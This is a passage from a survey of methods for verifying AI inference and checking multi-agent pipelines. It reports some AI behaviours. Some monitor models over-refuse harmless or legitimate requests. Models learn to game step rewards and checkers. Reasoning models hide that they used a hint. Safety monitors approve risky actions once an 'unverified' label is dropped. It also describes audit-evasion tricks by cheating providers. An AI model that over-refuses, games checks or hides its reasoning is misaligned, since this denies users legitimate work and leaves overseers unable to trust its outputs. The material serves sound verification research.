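Here $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights, $a_i$ the previous layer's activations, and $\phi$ a fixed function. Suppose two activations of 2 and 3 feed into a point with weights of 0.5 and 1, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The result should be 4. A substitute model with weights of 0.5 and 0.9 would produce 3.7, and the check would fail.

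The path has to run all the way back to the input because similar models differ little in their early layers. When Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A check at a single random point would often fall in an early layer and detect nothing. The customer also knows the input, so the provider cannot invent the end of the path.

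Committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4 milliseconds, on the same machine where zkLLM needed 388 seconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM.

To gain this speed, the protocol gives up the zero-knowledge property, so each audit reveals some of the provider's weights. It also gives the customer less certainty, because it is designed mainly to detect a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's real trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge better traces for Llama-2-7B by numerical optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing, but they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

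A provider that changes only one number is much harder to catch. If one of a layer's 4,096 activations is false, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. Checking more paths raises the chance of detection but makes the proof larger. For language models, protection against a provider that can alter the output in any way remains an open problem. Quantization may also be hard to detect, because the verifier has to allow for rounding error in honest runs and a quantized copy's activations can be close to the original's.

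Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for customers who can send the same request to two providers, at least one of them honest. If the answers differ, the customer compares the two computations at their midpoint and continues with the half in which they first diverge. For a computation of a million steps, 20 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the customer can check directly. Two honest providers would have to produce identical numbers, or rounding differences would set off a dispute. Few proprietary models have two independent providers, so the protocol suits open-weight models better.

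### Counting tokens the customer never sees

CoIn, a 2025 method summarised in *IMMACULATE*, is designed to expose inflated counts of hidden reasoning tokens. The provider represents the tokens as embeddings, lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and commits to them in a Merkle tree. The tree lets a verifier check the number of tokens without reading the reasoning. A second check tests whether the embeddings are relevant, so that the provider can't fill the tree with meaningless padding.

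A provider could still produce plausible filler with a cheaper model. The token count would match the tree and the text would be on topic, but the customer would pay for tokens that the advertised model never generated.

*IMMACULATE* addresses overbilling by including the token count in its proof. Every billed token must correspond to a recorded choice whose logits are close to those of the committed model. Filler from a cheaper model should therefore produce unusually large distances. The paper bases this on a mathematical argument that overbilling is a form of model substitution, and reports no separate experiment testing it.

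A provider that charges by the token can raise the bill by splitting the same text into more tokens. Velasco and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis *IMMACULATE* also describes, propose charging by the character instead, which would remove some of the incentive to overcharge. This works for text the customer can see and count, but a provider can pad hidden text under either price, so the customer still needs evidence of how the provider produced it.

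## Checking intermediate outputs in a system of many calls

A correctly executed call can still return a wrong answer, so anyone who relies on a system of many calls also needs to check that each output is fit for the next step. These checks compare the output with the facts or the task rather than with a reference copy of the model.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a pipeline of four agents (model calls with fixed roles) that writes financial reports. The researcher copies figures from a company's filings, the analyst calculates changes and ratios, the writer turns them into prose, and the reviewer checks the report for consistency. In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to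 supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which has no source documents, finds the report consistent and approves it. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a figure of about $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure would have shown a fall of about 4%.

A step check covers an intermediate output before the next step uses it, while a final check covers only the finished report. Right after the researcher's step, the verifier only has to compare one number with the filing. In the finished report, the verifier also has to work out that a sentence about cost pressures depends on that number.

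### Outcome and process supervision

The distinction between outcome and process supervision comes from research on training models to reason. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two as ways to train a model on grade-school maths problems. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the model's final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step.

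The two methods had similar error rates on final answers. Without further aids, the model trained on outcomes got 23.5% of problems wrong and the one trained on worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. They differed more in how often a correct answer came from faulty reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer of 1/4, but the same method fails for almost any other fraction. Among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers contained at least one mistake, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These rates are rough, and the 12.4% figure ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether both human raters or only one had to find a mistake.

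At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a larger advantage on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used them to train a reward model, which is a model that scores solutions. It estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t.$$

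Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 0.60. If one of them drops to 10%, the score falls to about 0.06.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among many candidate solutions to the same problem. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3% for picking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

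*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data covers enough cases, the extra data needed to learn from outcomes instead of feedback on each step grows at most polynomially with task length. Any large gap between the two methods in practice would then come from the training algorithms. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for a correct final judgement also became better at locating the first wrong step.

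The effect was weaker when models reviewed the work of agents, with gains of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Judging a mathematical answer usually requires checking each step. An agent, however, often fails because it left out an action or stopped looking too early, so there may be no wrong step to find. Rewarding individual steps still seems to help when training agents. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained this way outperformed one trained on outcomes alone, whose reward stopped rising after 200 training steps.

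### The Snowball experiment

Those studies changed how developers trained models, whereas Singh and Pawar added checks to a running pipeline without changing its models. They used 140 questions about company filings, all with known answers. After the researcher's step, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all, moving dollar amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

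In one experiment, they looked for these errors in each agent's output. GPT-4o, judging by plausibility alone, detected 72.0% of them after the researcher's step but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones detected 91.9% and 67.1%. Together, the two methods missed 23.7% of the errors in the final report. Singh and Pawar take the decline in detection as evidence that each agent's rewriting hides errors. Part of the decline may have a harmless cause, because later agents leave out some figures, and any errors in those figures are no longer there to detect.

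Better models improved detection only up to a point. The best model tested at the researcher's step, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0%. All of the models tested there did worse on dollar amounts than on percentages, because a cost figure that is 13% too high looks normal to a reader who doesn't have the filing.

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | No checks | Final check | Check at each handoff |
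|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any of the errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. However, their final check could only detect errors, whereas each step check passed a correction to the next agent. Since the final check could not remove errors, its gain of 2.3 points, or about eight errors, is probably chance. The comparison shows that correcting errors works better than only detecting them, but not whether checking single steps works better than checking the whole report once. To test that, the final check would have to be able to send the report back with the same corrections.

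Such a check might have done well. The third of Singh and Pawar's step checks caught 10.7% of the original 346 errors, but only about a quarter of the 346 were still in the text by then, so it caught more than two fifths of those that remained. Singh and Pawar estimate that errors escaped the three checks with probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and they treat the last figure as a sign that an error is nearly impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative. However, they calculated all three figures from the original 346 errors, including those no longer in the text. The number-matching program in the earlier experiment also found two thirds of the errors in the final reports.

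The estimated probabilities also give a prediction for the whole pipeline:

$$0.246\times 0.483\times 0.893\approx 0.106.$$

10.6% of errors should have survived, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that agents rounded or reformatted. Another likely reason is that the checks are not independent, because all three can miss a number in an awkward format. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. An early check is therefore valuable, although this experiment favoured it by placing every error in the first step. An error that the writer introduced would have appeared only at the third check.

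The lower quality score is weak evidence that checking made the reports worse. The evaluator judged consistency without knowing the correct figures, so a fluent report built on a false number could score well. The first two versions' scores also differ by 0.28, even though both versions wrote their reports in the same way. Some of the decline occurred because, in 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one.

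All the checks had the correct values to compare with. A deployed system would first have to extract these values from the filings, and could make mistakes. Singh and Pawar did not test errors smaller than 5%, which might be more common in practice and harder to catch.

### Rules, sources and second models

Developers can choose between three kinds of step check, which differ in what they compare the output with.

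| Kind of check | Question about the Boeing report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Is the cost a dollar amount with a unit and a year? | A wrong amount in the right format |
| Test against a source | Does the filing give the same amount? | The right amount used for the wrong purpose |
| Second model | Does the filing support the writer's explanation? | Mistakes that both models tend to make |

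A system can combine several kinds of checks on intermediate outputs. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a verification system for financial questions that checks intermediate arithmetic and where citations come from, without access to the correct answers.

Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, call a check written as ordinary program logic a gate, and a model that answers a question no gate can answer a judge. They set four conditions for a check to count as verification:

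- The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the output.
- The controlling program enforces the verdict, so the model that produced the output cannot treat it as advice.
- Each check covers one level of the task, such as a single step, the way the steps fit together or the final answer. A rejection then shows which level to redo.
- The number of rejections is limited. When the system reaches the limit, it declines to answer and names the level that failed.

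The final check in the Snowball experiment did not meet the second condition, because nothing had to act on its verdict. The step checks met it only partly, because they passed corrections to the next agent as instructions, which it sometimes failed to carry out.

Afoud and Wu tested part of their design in 47 runs of a small Llama model, using five questions that each require four linked facts. The two versions without checks kept calling tools until they reached a limit and never produced an answer. A version with gates answered four of the five questions correctly and declined the other, and a second pass gave exactly the same results. That version also had loop controls, such as a refusal to repeat the same action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that these alone might explain the improvement.

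In the pilot, gates produced eight of the nine corrections. A judge produced the other by catching an answer that was just a placeholder the model had copied, and Afoud and Wu could then write a three-line gate for that error. Another judge rejected all five of the agent's plans that it reviewed, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two descriptions referred to the same thing, which no plan can guarantee before the search has run. Afoud and Wu suggest running judges during development, writing gates for the errors they catch repeatedly, and keeping judges in the deployed system only for questions of meaning.

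The pilot is too small to show how well any of this works. It also produced no confident wrong answers, which are the failure Afoud and Wu set out to study.

### How the label "unverified" disappears

A check is also useless if its result doesn't reach the step that needs it. Suppose an agent proposes giving a contractor access to a company's data, and notes that a planning agent says the action is authorised but nobody has verified this. A summariser shortens the note to "this action is authorised". Hu (2026) calls this verification-status laundering in *Silence Is Endorsement*, because the summary keeps the claim but drops the warning.

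Hu wrote 40 risky actions that a monitor should approve only with verified authorisation, and gave them to 11 models acting as safety monitors. Hu changed only the words around the claim, keeping the action and the claim the same. Approval rates for five of the monitors show how much the wording mattered.

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | No marking | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
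| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the marking, the monitors treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Mistral-7B approved every action, even when the claim came with a note that it was unverified.

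Ordinary software loses the marking without any attacker. Hu found that five models that compress notes for an agent's memory dropped the warning from 36–90% of the notes. Summarisers dropped it in 10–13% of cases. When Hu passed the notes through a summariser and then a memory compressor, the monitors' approval of risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%, depending on the monitor. The monitors had also judged actions poorly while the warning was in place. Qwen2.5-14B rejected all 16 harmless requests in the test with the warning and none after this processing, so it was reacting more to the word "unverified" than to the request.

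Better summaries only partly solve the problem. With a more faithful summariser, 98% of notes kept the warning, but the monitors still approved 43 to 48% of risky actions. The summariser tended to state the authorisation first and move the warning to the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the claim. Hu also told the monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This worked for two Qwen models, made a smaller one worse, and led Llama to reject many legitimate requests.

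Hu therefore recommends storing the status outside the prose, in a field that is attached to the claim and that the monitor reads directly. In the Boeing pipeline, each figure could have a record with its value, its page in the filing and the result of its last check. Hu has not built such a system. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

### The case for judging only results

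Every step check needs a standard for a good intermediate output, but many tasks have no single right intermediate output. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that analyse data, notes that an analyst can usually approach the same task in countless ways. One agent might clean two tables before joining them, and another might join them first. A check that expects one order would reject the other even if both give the same result, a problem that checking the final output avoids.

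However, the survey also warns of silent failures, where an agent returns a plausible but wrong result without an error message, so it recommends routine checks at key steps. The two points are compatible if a step check tests only what every valid route must preserve. For example, joining a table of customers to a table of regions should not change the number of customers, whichever method the agent uses.

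Checking one model's output with a second model gives less protection when both tend to miss the same errors. If each model misses 10% of errors independently, 1% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 10% do. Afoud and Wu used the same model as both agent and judge, and they expect such a judge to be least reliable on the cases where the agent is also least reliable. They propose using a stronger model as the judge, or restricting the judge to narrow questions such as whether a particular passage supports an answer.

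*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues against barring AI from fields such as medicine, lending or criminal justice until its internal workings can be explained. It treats how a system works and whether a particular use of it is acceptable as separate questions. Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability and the power to withdraw a licence when they let a surgeon operate, and they don't need a theory of how she thinks. The paper also cites a clinical study with a 53-point gap between the hazards detectable in a model's internal representations and those reflected in its output, so the model would still have given poor warnings even if someone could read its internals perfectly.

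One proposal is to authorise each use separately, because a model can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. The proposal cites an experiment in which consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a complex management problem correctly than those without it, although AI helped on many other tasks. Authorisation would require a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a way to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Strength in some of these would not make up for the lack of another.

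A model with deceptive aims could pass every outside test. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting the internals may be the most direct way to detect such aims, but deny that it should decide every deployment. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, give more weight to inspection. They want independent evaluators to have access to the internals of the most advanced models, because a model's behaviour can change with its context and outside tests can't cover every context. Their argument supports wider access, but is consistent with the claim that access alone doesn't justify deployment.

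Konrad and colleagues' argument applies only partly to step checks, because it concerns a model's internals, not the outputs passed between calls. A complete log of passed step checks would not justify deployment by itself either. But independent checking is one of their requirements, and step checks are one way to provide it in a long pipeline.

### Faults in how components fit together

Judging only results also makes it hard to find out what went wrong. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights from a database, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to that crisis, so a moment of stress ends up as a formal report.

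An audit of the language model alone would find that it responded sensibly to the crisis described in its input. An audit of the whole chatbot might find that it escalates too often, but not why. The database, the classifier and the language model may also belong to different companies that can each see only their own part. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes between components. They support this with examples and a review of existing audits, but do not measure how many faults such tracing would find. They also note that publishing safety instructions could help attackers get around them.

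Step checks can miss this kind of fault too. One question in Afoud and Wu's pilot asked for the son of an Italian navigator who explored the eastern coast of a certain continent. The second of the agent's four planned steps returned the wrong man. The third step was supposed to look up who had explored "the region" found in the second, although the second had returned a person. It returned James Cook. Every check passed because each result was of the expected type and appeared in a retrieved document.

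The fault was in the plan, which connected two incompatible steps. A gate between them could have caught it without a model, by comparing the type of result the first step produces with the type the second step needs. Afoud and Wu include such a check in their design but did not build it for the pilot.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning gives a verifier a ready-made but imperfect record of intermediate steps, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and may leave out what influenced the answer. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models often did not reveal that they had used a hint in the prompt. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning overseers can learn less about the model's behaviour from its reasoning.

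A verifier can still check whether the statements in the reasoning are true, and a false one is a good reason to look closer. Even if all of them are true, the answer may depend on something the model didn't mention. Tool calls, retrieved documents and files passed between steps are better evidence of what happened, provided the surrounding software, rather than the model, records them. They show what a step received and produced, but not how the model got from one to the other.

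### When a check becomes a training target

If developers use a good step check as a training reward, as they may be tempted to, the model can learn to pass the check without doing better work. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, step rewards give denser feedback than outcome rewards but are easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly.

Suppose a developer gives a model one point for every step that a checker accepts. A correct solution in three steps earns three points, while a wrong one with nine trivial steps and one mistake earns nine. The model will learn to pad its solutions. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that step rewards are safe only if the actions that earn the highest total reward are always among those that lead to the best final outcome. Because this condition depends on the total over the whole task, a developer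 cannot establish it by examining each step's score separately.

One way to satisfy the condition is potential-based shaping, which rewards each step by the change in an estimate of progress. If the estimate goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and back to 0.2, the rewards are 0.3 and −0.3, which add up to zero. The developer must also set the estimate to the same value at the end of every attempt, so that only the reward for the actual outcome distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

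Even a carefully trained checker makes errors that a model can learn to exploit. To find such errors, Lightman and colleagues selected wrong solutions that their reward model rated highly and sent them to human labellers. In a smaller simulation, this method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Training a model to maximise the same scores would reward such solutions. Training on human feedback can likewise make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them, according to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues that Konrad and colleagues cite. A developer who uses a check for training therefore needs a separate check, kept out of training, to find out whether the model's work has improved.

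## Setting the number of calls to check

Replays, proofs and step checks all require extra computation, so verifiers usually apply them to a random sample of calls. The sample size depends on how often the provider deviates, how reliably a check detects a deviation, and how much risk of missing deviations the verifier accepts.

### The spot-check formula

Suppose a provider deviates on a share $a$ of its calls, and a check catches a deviating call with probability $d$. One random check then exposes the provider with probability $ad$. If the checks are independent, the probability that all $N$ of them miss is $(1-ad)^N$. A verifier who accepts a probability $h$ of missing everything therefore needs

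$$N=\frac{\log h}{\log(1-ad)}.$$

For $h$ = 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of calls that deviate | Chance that a check catches one | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 0.03% | 100% | about 10,000 |
| One in a million | 100% | about 3 million |

The second row is the example in *IMMACULATE*. The 0.03% figure is the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 to affect. When $ad$ is small, $N$ is close to $3/(ad)$, so halving either $a$ or $d$ roughly doubles the number of calls to check.

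Total traffic does not appear in the formula. A random check hits a deviating call with probability $a$ whether the provider answers ten thousand calls a day or a billion, so 299 checks give the same assurance in both cases. The formula overstates the number of checks needed only for very small services. If there are 100 calls and one of them deviates, a verifier with a perfect check needs only 95 checks instead of 299. The same share means more altered calls in a larger service, so one in a million is 1,000 a day for a provider that answers a billion calls daily.

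### When honest calls raise alarms

The formula assumes that a check never flags an honest call. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 3,000 checks of an honest provider produce about 30 false alarms, so a verifier can't treat one alarm as proof of deviation. If the check also flags only 1% of deviating calls, checking more calls doesn't help the verifier tell them from honest ones.

One remedy is to make false positives very rare. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* shows that an honest provider's chance of at least one alarm is at most the number of checks times the false-positive rate per check. If each check flags at most 1 in 60,000 honest calls, that chance is at most 5% over 3,000 checks.

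*IMMACULATE*'s estimated rate of less than 1 in 100,000 meets this condition. For extra safety, its auditor rejects a provider only after a fourth alarm among a day's 3,000 checks, so an honest provider fails less than once in 10 million days. This lowers the chance of catching the provider in the table's second row from 95% to about 35% a day. With daily audits, though, that provider would still almost certainly fail at least once within a month.

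If false positives are more common, the verifier must count alarms and compare the total with the number expected from an honest provider. Suppose a check flags half of all deviating calls and 1% of honest ones. An honest provider then triggers alarms in 1% of checks, and a provider that deviates on 10% of calls triggers them in 5.9%. The next table shows how many checks the verifier needs to limit the risk of accusing an honest provider and the risk of clearing a deviating one to 5% each.

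| Share of calls that deviate | No false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | about 160 |
| 1% | 598 | about 5,500 |

When the share of substituted calls is ten times smaller, detecting them takes ten times as many checks if there are no false positives, but about 34 times as many if there are, because the extra alarms have to stand out from random variation in the number of false ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proves that, for a substituted share $a$, the number of requests needed grows in proportion to $1/a$ if the substitute often gives answers that the claimed model almost never would, and in proportion to $1/a^2$ if the two models' answers overlap too much for that.

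Its audit method, IRIS, prompts models for random numbers or strings, and many pairs of models differ enough in their answers for the rule that requires fewer requests to apply. In tests on commercial models, detecting diversion of 5, 10, 20 and 40% of calls took a median of about 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests, respectively. These figures exclude pairs that IRIS could not separate well, many of which were closely related models. They are also based on how well the scores rank honest and diluted endpoints. The version with a threshold fixed in advance needs more requests and follows the $1/a^2$ rule.

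### Counting unusual answers

How the verifier pools evidence matters as much as how much it collects. Averaging over many calls dilutes a deviation that affects only a few, such as the single 4-bit answer among 20 in a Token-DiFR batch. When only some calls are diverted, it is better to pool the tokens within each answer, decide whether that answer is suspicious, and then count the suspicious answers.

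*API-TAIL* (2026) tests this approach on open-weight models, using only the returned text. A local copy of the claimed model computes each token's surprisal $s_t$, the negative logarithm of its probability. The score compares this with the average surprisal $H_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ that the model itself would produce at that position:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

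An answer counts as suspicious if $z$ is above 3. Before counting suspicious answers, the method chooses the single temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. This removes most of the effect of legitimate differences in settings, which shift all the answers together, but a substitute model's answers still stand out individually. The alarm threshold comes from local runs of the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

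With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The next table shows how often it detected diversion to a related model.

| Claimed model, substitute and answer length | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it, served by Gemma-4-26B-A4B, up to 400 tokens | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| The same pair, up to 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |
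| Qwen3.8-27B, served by Qwen3.6-27B from a third party, up to 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same pair, up to 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, served by Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform, up to 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows a serious gap in detection, since the same substitute was fairly easy to detect when another company served it. In the other cases, longer answers helped because they contain more tokens to pool.

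On short answers, the MMD test and the rank test never detected 10% diversion with 200 requests. The comparison puts both tests at a disadvantage, because their inventors designed them for a single reference and *API-TAIL* calibrated them across the whole range of honest configurations. But *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* also found the rank test weak against dilution. With 20% of calls diverted and 32 requests, the rank test's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.995 for IRIS.

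### Drawing the sample

The formula is valid only if the provider cannot predict which calls the verifier will check. Zhu and colleagues therefore want audit prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *VeriLLM* (2025) is a design for services run by many independent operators, who cannot tell live requests from checks. It chooses which parts of a computation to audit only after the operators have committed to their results.

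*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) shows why that order matters. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to deploy their protocol. In their protocol, the provider commits to the values at the boundaries between parts of a model's computation, then proves a random selection of the parts. If the random choice depends only on the commitment, the provider can keep changing the commitment until the selection misses the false parts. In a test with GPT-2, 2 of 25 parts were false and each selection covered 10. A selection should have caught the fraud 65% of the time, but a cheating provider needed only about three attempts, at 12.5 milliseconds each, to avoid detection. The remedy is to accept only one commitment per request and then add a random number that the provider could not have known.

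The sample must also cover every kind of traffic. If a provider diverts only programming requests, an auditor who sends only general questions will never find the deviation, however large $N$ is. A verifier who wants separate assurance about each of ten regions or types of request needs a full sample from each, which raises the total from 299 checks to 2,990.

Checks can also be less independent than they look. During Anthropic's routing fault, the system tended to send a user back to the same server. With such routing, a verifier may learn little more from 299 checks on one account than from one check, so it should spread them over accounts, locations and times. Lim and Yong save computation by packing twelve requests into one proof, but all twelve then share one random selection, so they don't count as twelve independent checks.

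### Recurring faults and single altered calls

Spot checks work well against accidents because a fault usually affects many calls until someone repairs it. Anthropic's routing fault misrouted 0.8% of requests at the start, when a check that always recognised a misrouted call would have needed a sample of 373 calls for a 95% chance of finding one. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, it would have needed 18. A real check would need more, depending on how visibly the fault changed the answers.

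They are also effective against cost-cutting, because the savings depend on how many calls the provider diverts. If a substitute costs a tenth as much to run, diverting half of all calls saves 45% of the computing cost, while diverting 1% saves only 0.9%. *IMMACULATE* therefore assumes that a dishonest provider deviates on at least 10% of requests. A verifier worried about smaller savings would need to assume a lower share, and the formula works for any share.

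A provider with a different motive may need to alter only one call. If the bank checks 1% of its loan decisions at random, an altered decision has at least a 99% chance of going undetected, even if the check is perfect. More traffic and more days of auditing don't help, because the provider doesn't repeat the alteration.

Lim and Yong's protocol has the same limit within a single call. In their run of Llama-2-70B, the provider proved the first and last of 163 parts and three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 parts is false, the audit has a 1.9% chance of catching it. If the provider falsifies one such part in every call, the chance of catching it at least once reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. If it falsifies a part in only one call, the verifier has a single 1.9% chance of catching it.

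### What the checks cost

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that replay has 3 to 5 times the throughput of generation, so replaying 1% of calls adds about 0.2 to 0.33% to the computation, or $2,000 to $3,300 on a monthly computing bill of $1 million. The increase would be closer to 1% for calls with long prompts and short answers, because the original call, like the replay, processes the prompt in a single pass.

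For a service with a million calls a day, checking 1% of calls means 10,000 checks a day. If the check is perfect, this gives a 95% chance of finding within a day a deviation that affects 0.03% of calls.

| Method | Calls covered | Added computation or lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1% | 0.2 to 0.33% |
| Replay | All | 20 to 33% |
| Attested hardware | All | about 3 to 20% |
| *IMMACULATE*'s proof | 1% | 4 to 9 times the original computation |
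| *IMMACULATE*'s proof | All | 400 to 900 times the original computation |

The rows for proofs use running time to measure computation, which is approximate because the prototype generates answers on GPUs and proofs on CPUs. Proofs are practical only if the sample is a tiny share of traffic. 3,000 proofs would add about 0.1 to 0.3% to the computation of a service with a billion calls a day, but would more than double it for a service with a million. Attestation can cover every call with less computation than a full replay, but it requires suitable chips and trust in their manufacturer.

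A text-only *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

### Stopping early

A fixed sample size wastes checks if the first few give strong evidence. But a verifier who runs an ordinary test after every call and stops at the first p-value below 5% has many chances of a false alarm, so the false-positive rate rises well above 5%. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this increase by treating the evidence as a series of bets.

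The verifier starts with an imaginary $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the provider were honest. Against an honest provider, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. The verifier can therefore look at the total after every check and reject the provider as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

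A verifier using the check that flags half of deviating calls and 1% of honest ones might bet that 10% of calls deviate. Each alarm then multiplies the money by 5.9, because alarms are 5.9 times as common when 10% of calls deviate as when none do. Each clean result multiplies it by about 0.95. Two alarms in the first 12 checks are enough to reject the provider, as are three in the first 48. If 10% of calls really do deviate, the verifier needs about 65 checks on average, compared with 160 for the fixed sample. If only 1% deviate, alarms are usually too rare to make up for the small losses on clean results, so the money tends to shrink and the test will usually never reject the provider. The verifier still has to decide in advance what share of deviating calls matters, or use a method that adjusts its bets as results come in.

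*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies the idea to providers that inflate bills by splitting text into more tokens. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number billed to get $E$. The auditor then multiplies the money by $1+\lambda E$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet.

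With $\lambda=0.07$, the paper's value for Llama-3.2-1B, three extra tokens per answer multiply the money by 1.21 on average. If every answer were exactly average, the money would pass $20 after 16 answers. Real answers vary, and the simulated audits of dishonest providers took up to about 70 answers. Audits of an honest provider, 150 for each of three models, raised no false alarms. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, so a proprietary provider would have to cooperate. The auditor can use old bills, so a provider that becomes honest when an audit begins may still fail.

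Tests of this kind also let the verifier choose the next call based on earlier results, according to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026). For example, if a programming request triggers an alarm, the verifier can check more programming requests without increasing the false-positive rate. *SLICE* (2026) adapts the approach to keep a running estimate of the share of calls that a provider diverts, with a margin of error that stays valid however often the verifier looks at it. This suits a customer who would tolerate 1% of calls being diverted but not 20%. The test of SLICE simulated diversion with real answers from two models whose replies barely overlapped, which is an easy case.

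### Penalties that make a low rate sufficient

Checks can also deter a provider that they would probably not catch. Lim and Yong give the condition for one cheating opportunity. If the verifier checks a share $c$ of calls, a check detects cheating with probability $d$, the penalty is $F$ and the gain is $g$, then cheating loses money on average when

$$c\,d\,F>g.$$

If the verifier checks 1% of calls and the check is perfect, the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain. In Lim and Yong's Llama-2-70B example, a check catches one false part only 1.9% of the time, so the penalty must exceed 53.7 times the gain even if the verifier audits every call. If it audits 10% of calls, the penalty must exceed 537 times the gain.

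Some decentralised services enforce penalties by requiring each provider to deposit cryptocurrency. In the service that *EigenAI* describes, random light audits carry no penalty and serve mainly as a deterrent, while a formal challenge can cost the provider part of its deposit. The paper argues that cheating loses money at any reasonable challenge rate.

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) dispute this kind of argument in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*. Suppose a service checks 1% of calls and takes 20% of the provider's deposit each time it catches the provider cheating. If the deposit is 500 times what the provider saves by cheating on one call, the expected penalty equals the saving. After the first penalty, the deposit is only 400 times the saving, so the expected penalty falls to 80% of the saving and cheating becomes profitable. Shang and colleagues estimate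 that cheating could add 1.5 to 8% to a provider's income in three such services, including EigenAI. These estimates depend on their assumptions about prices and how long providers stay.

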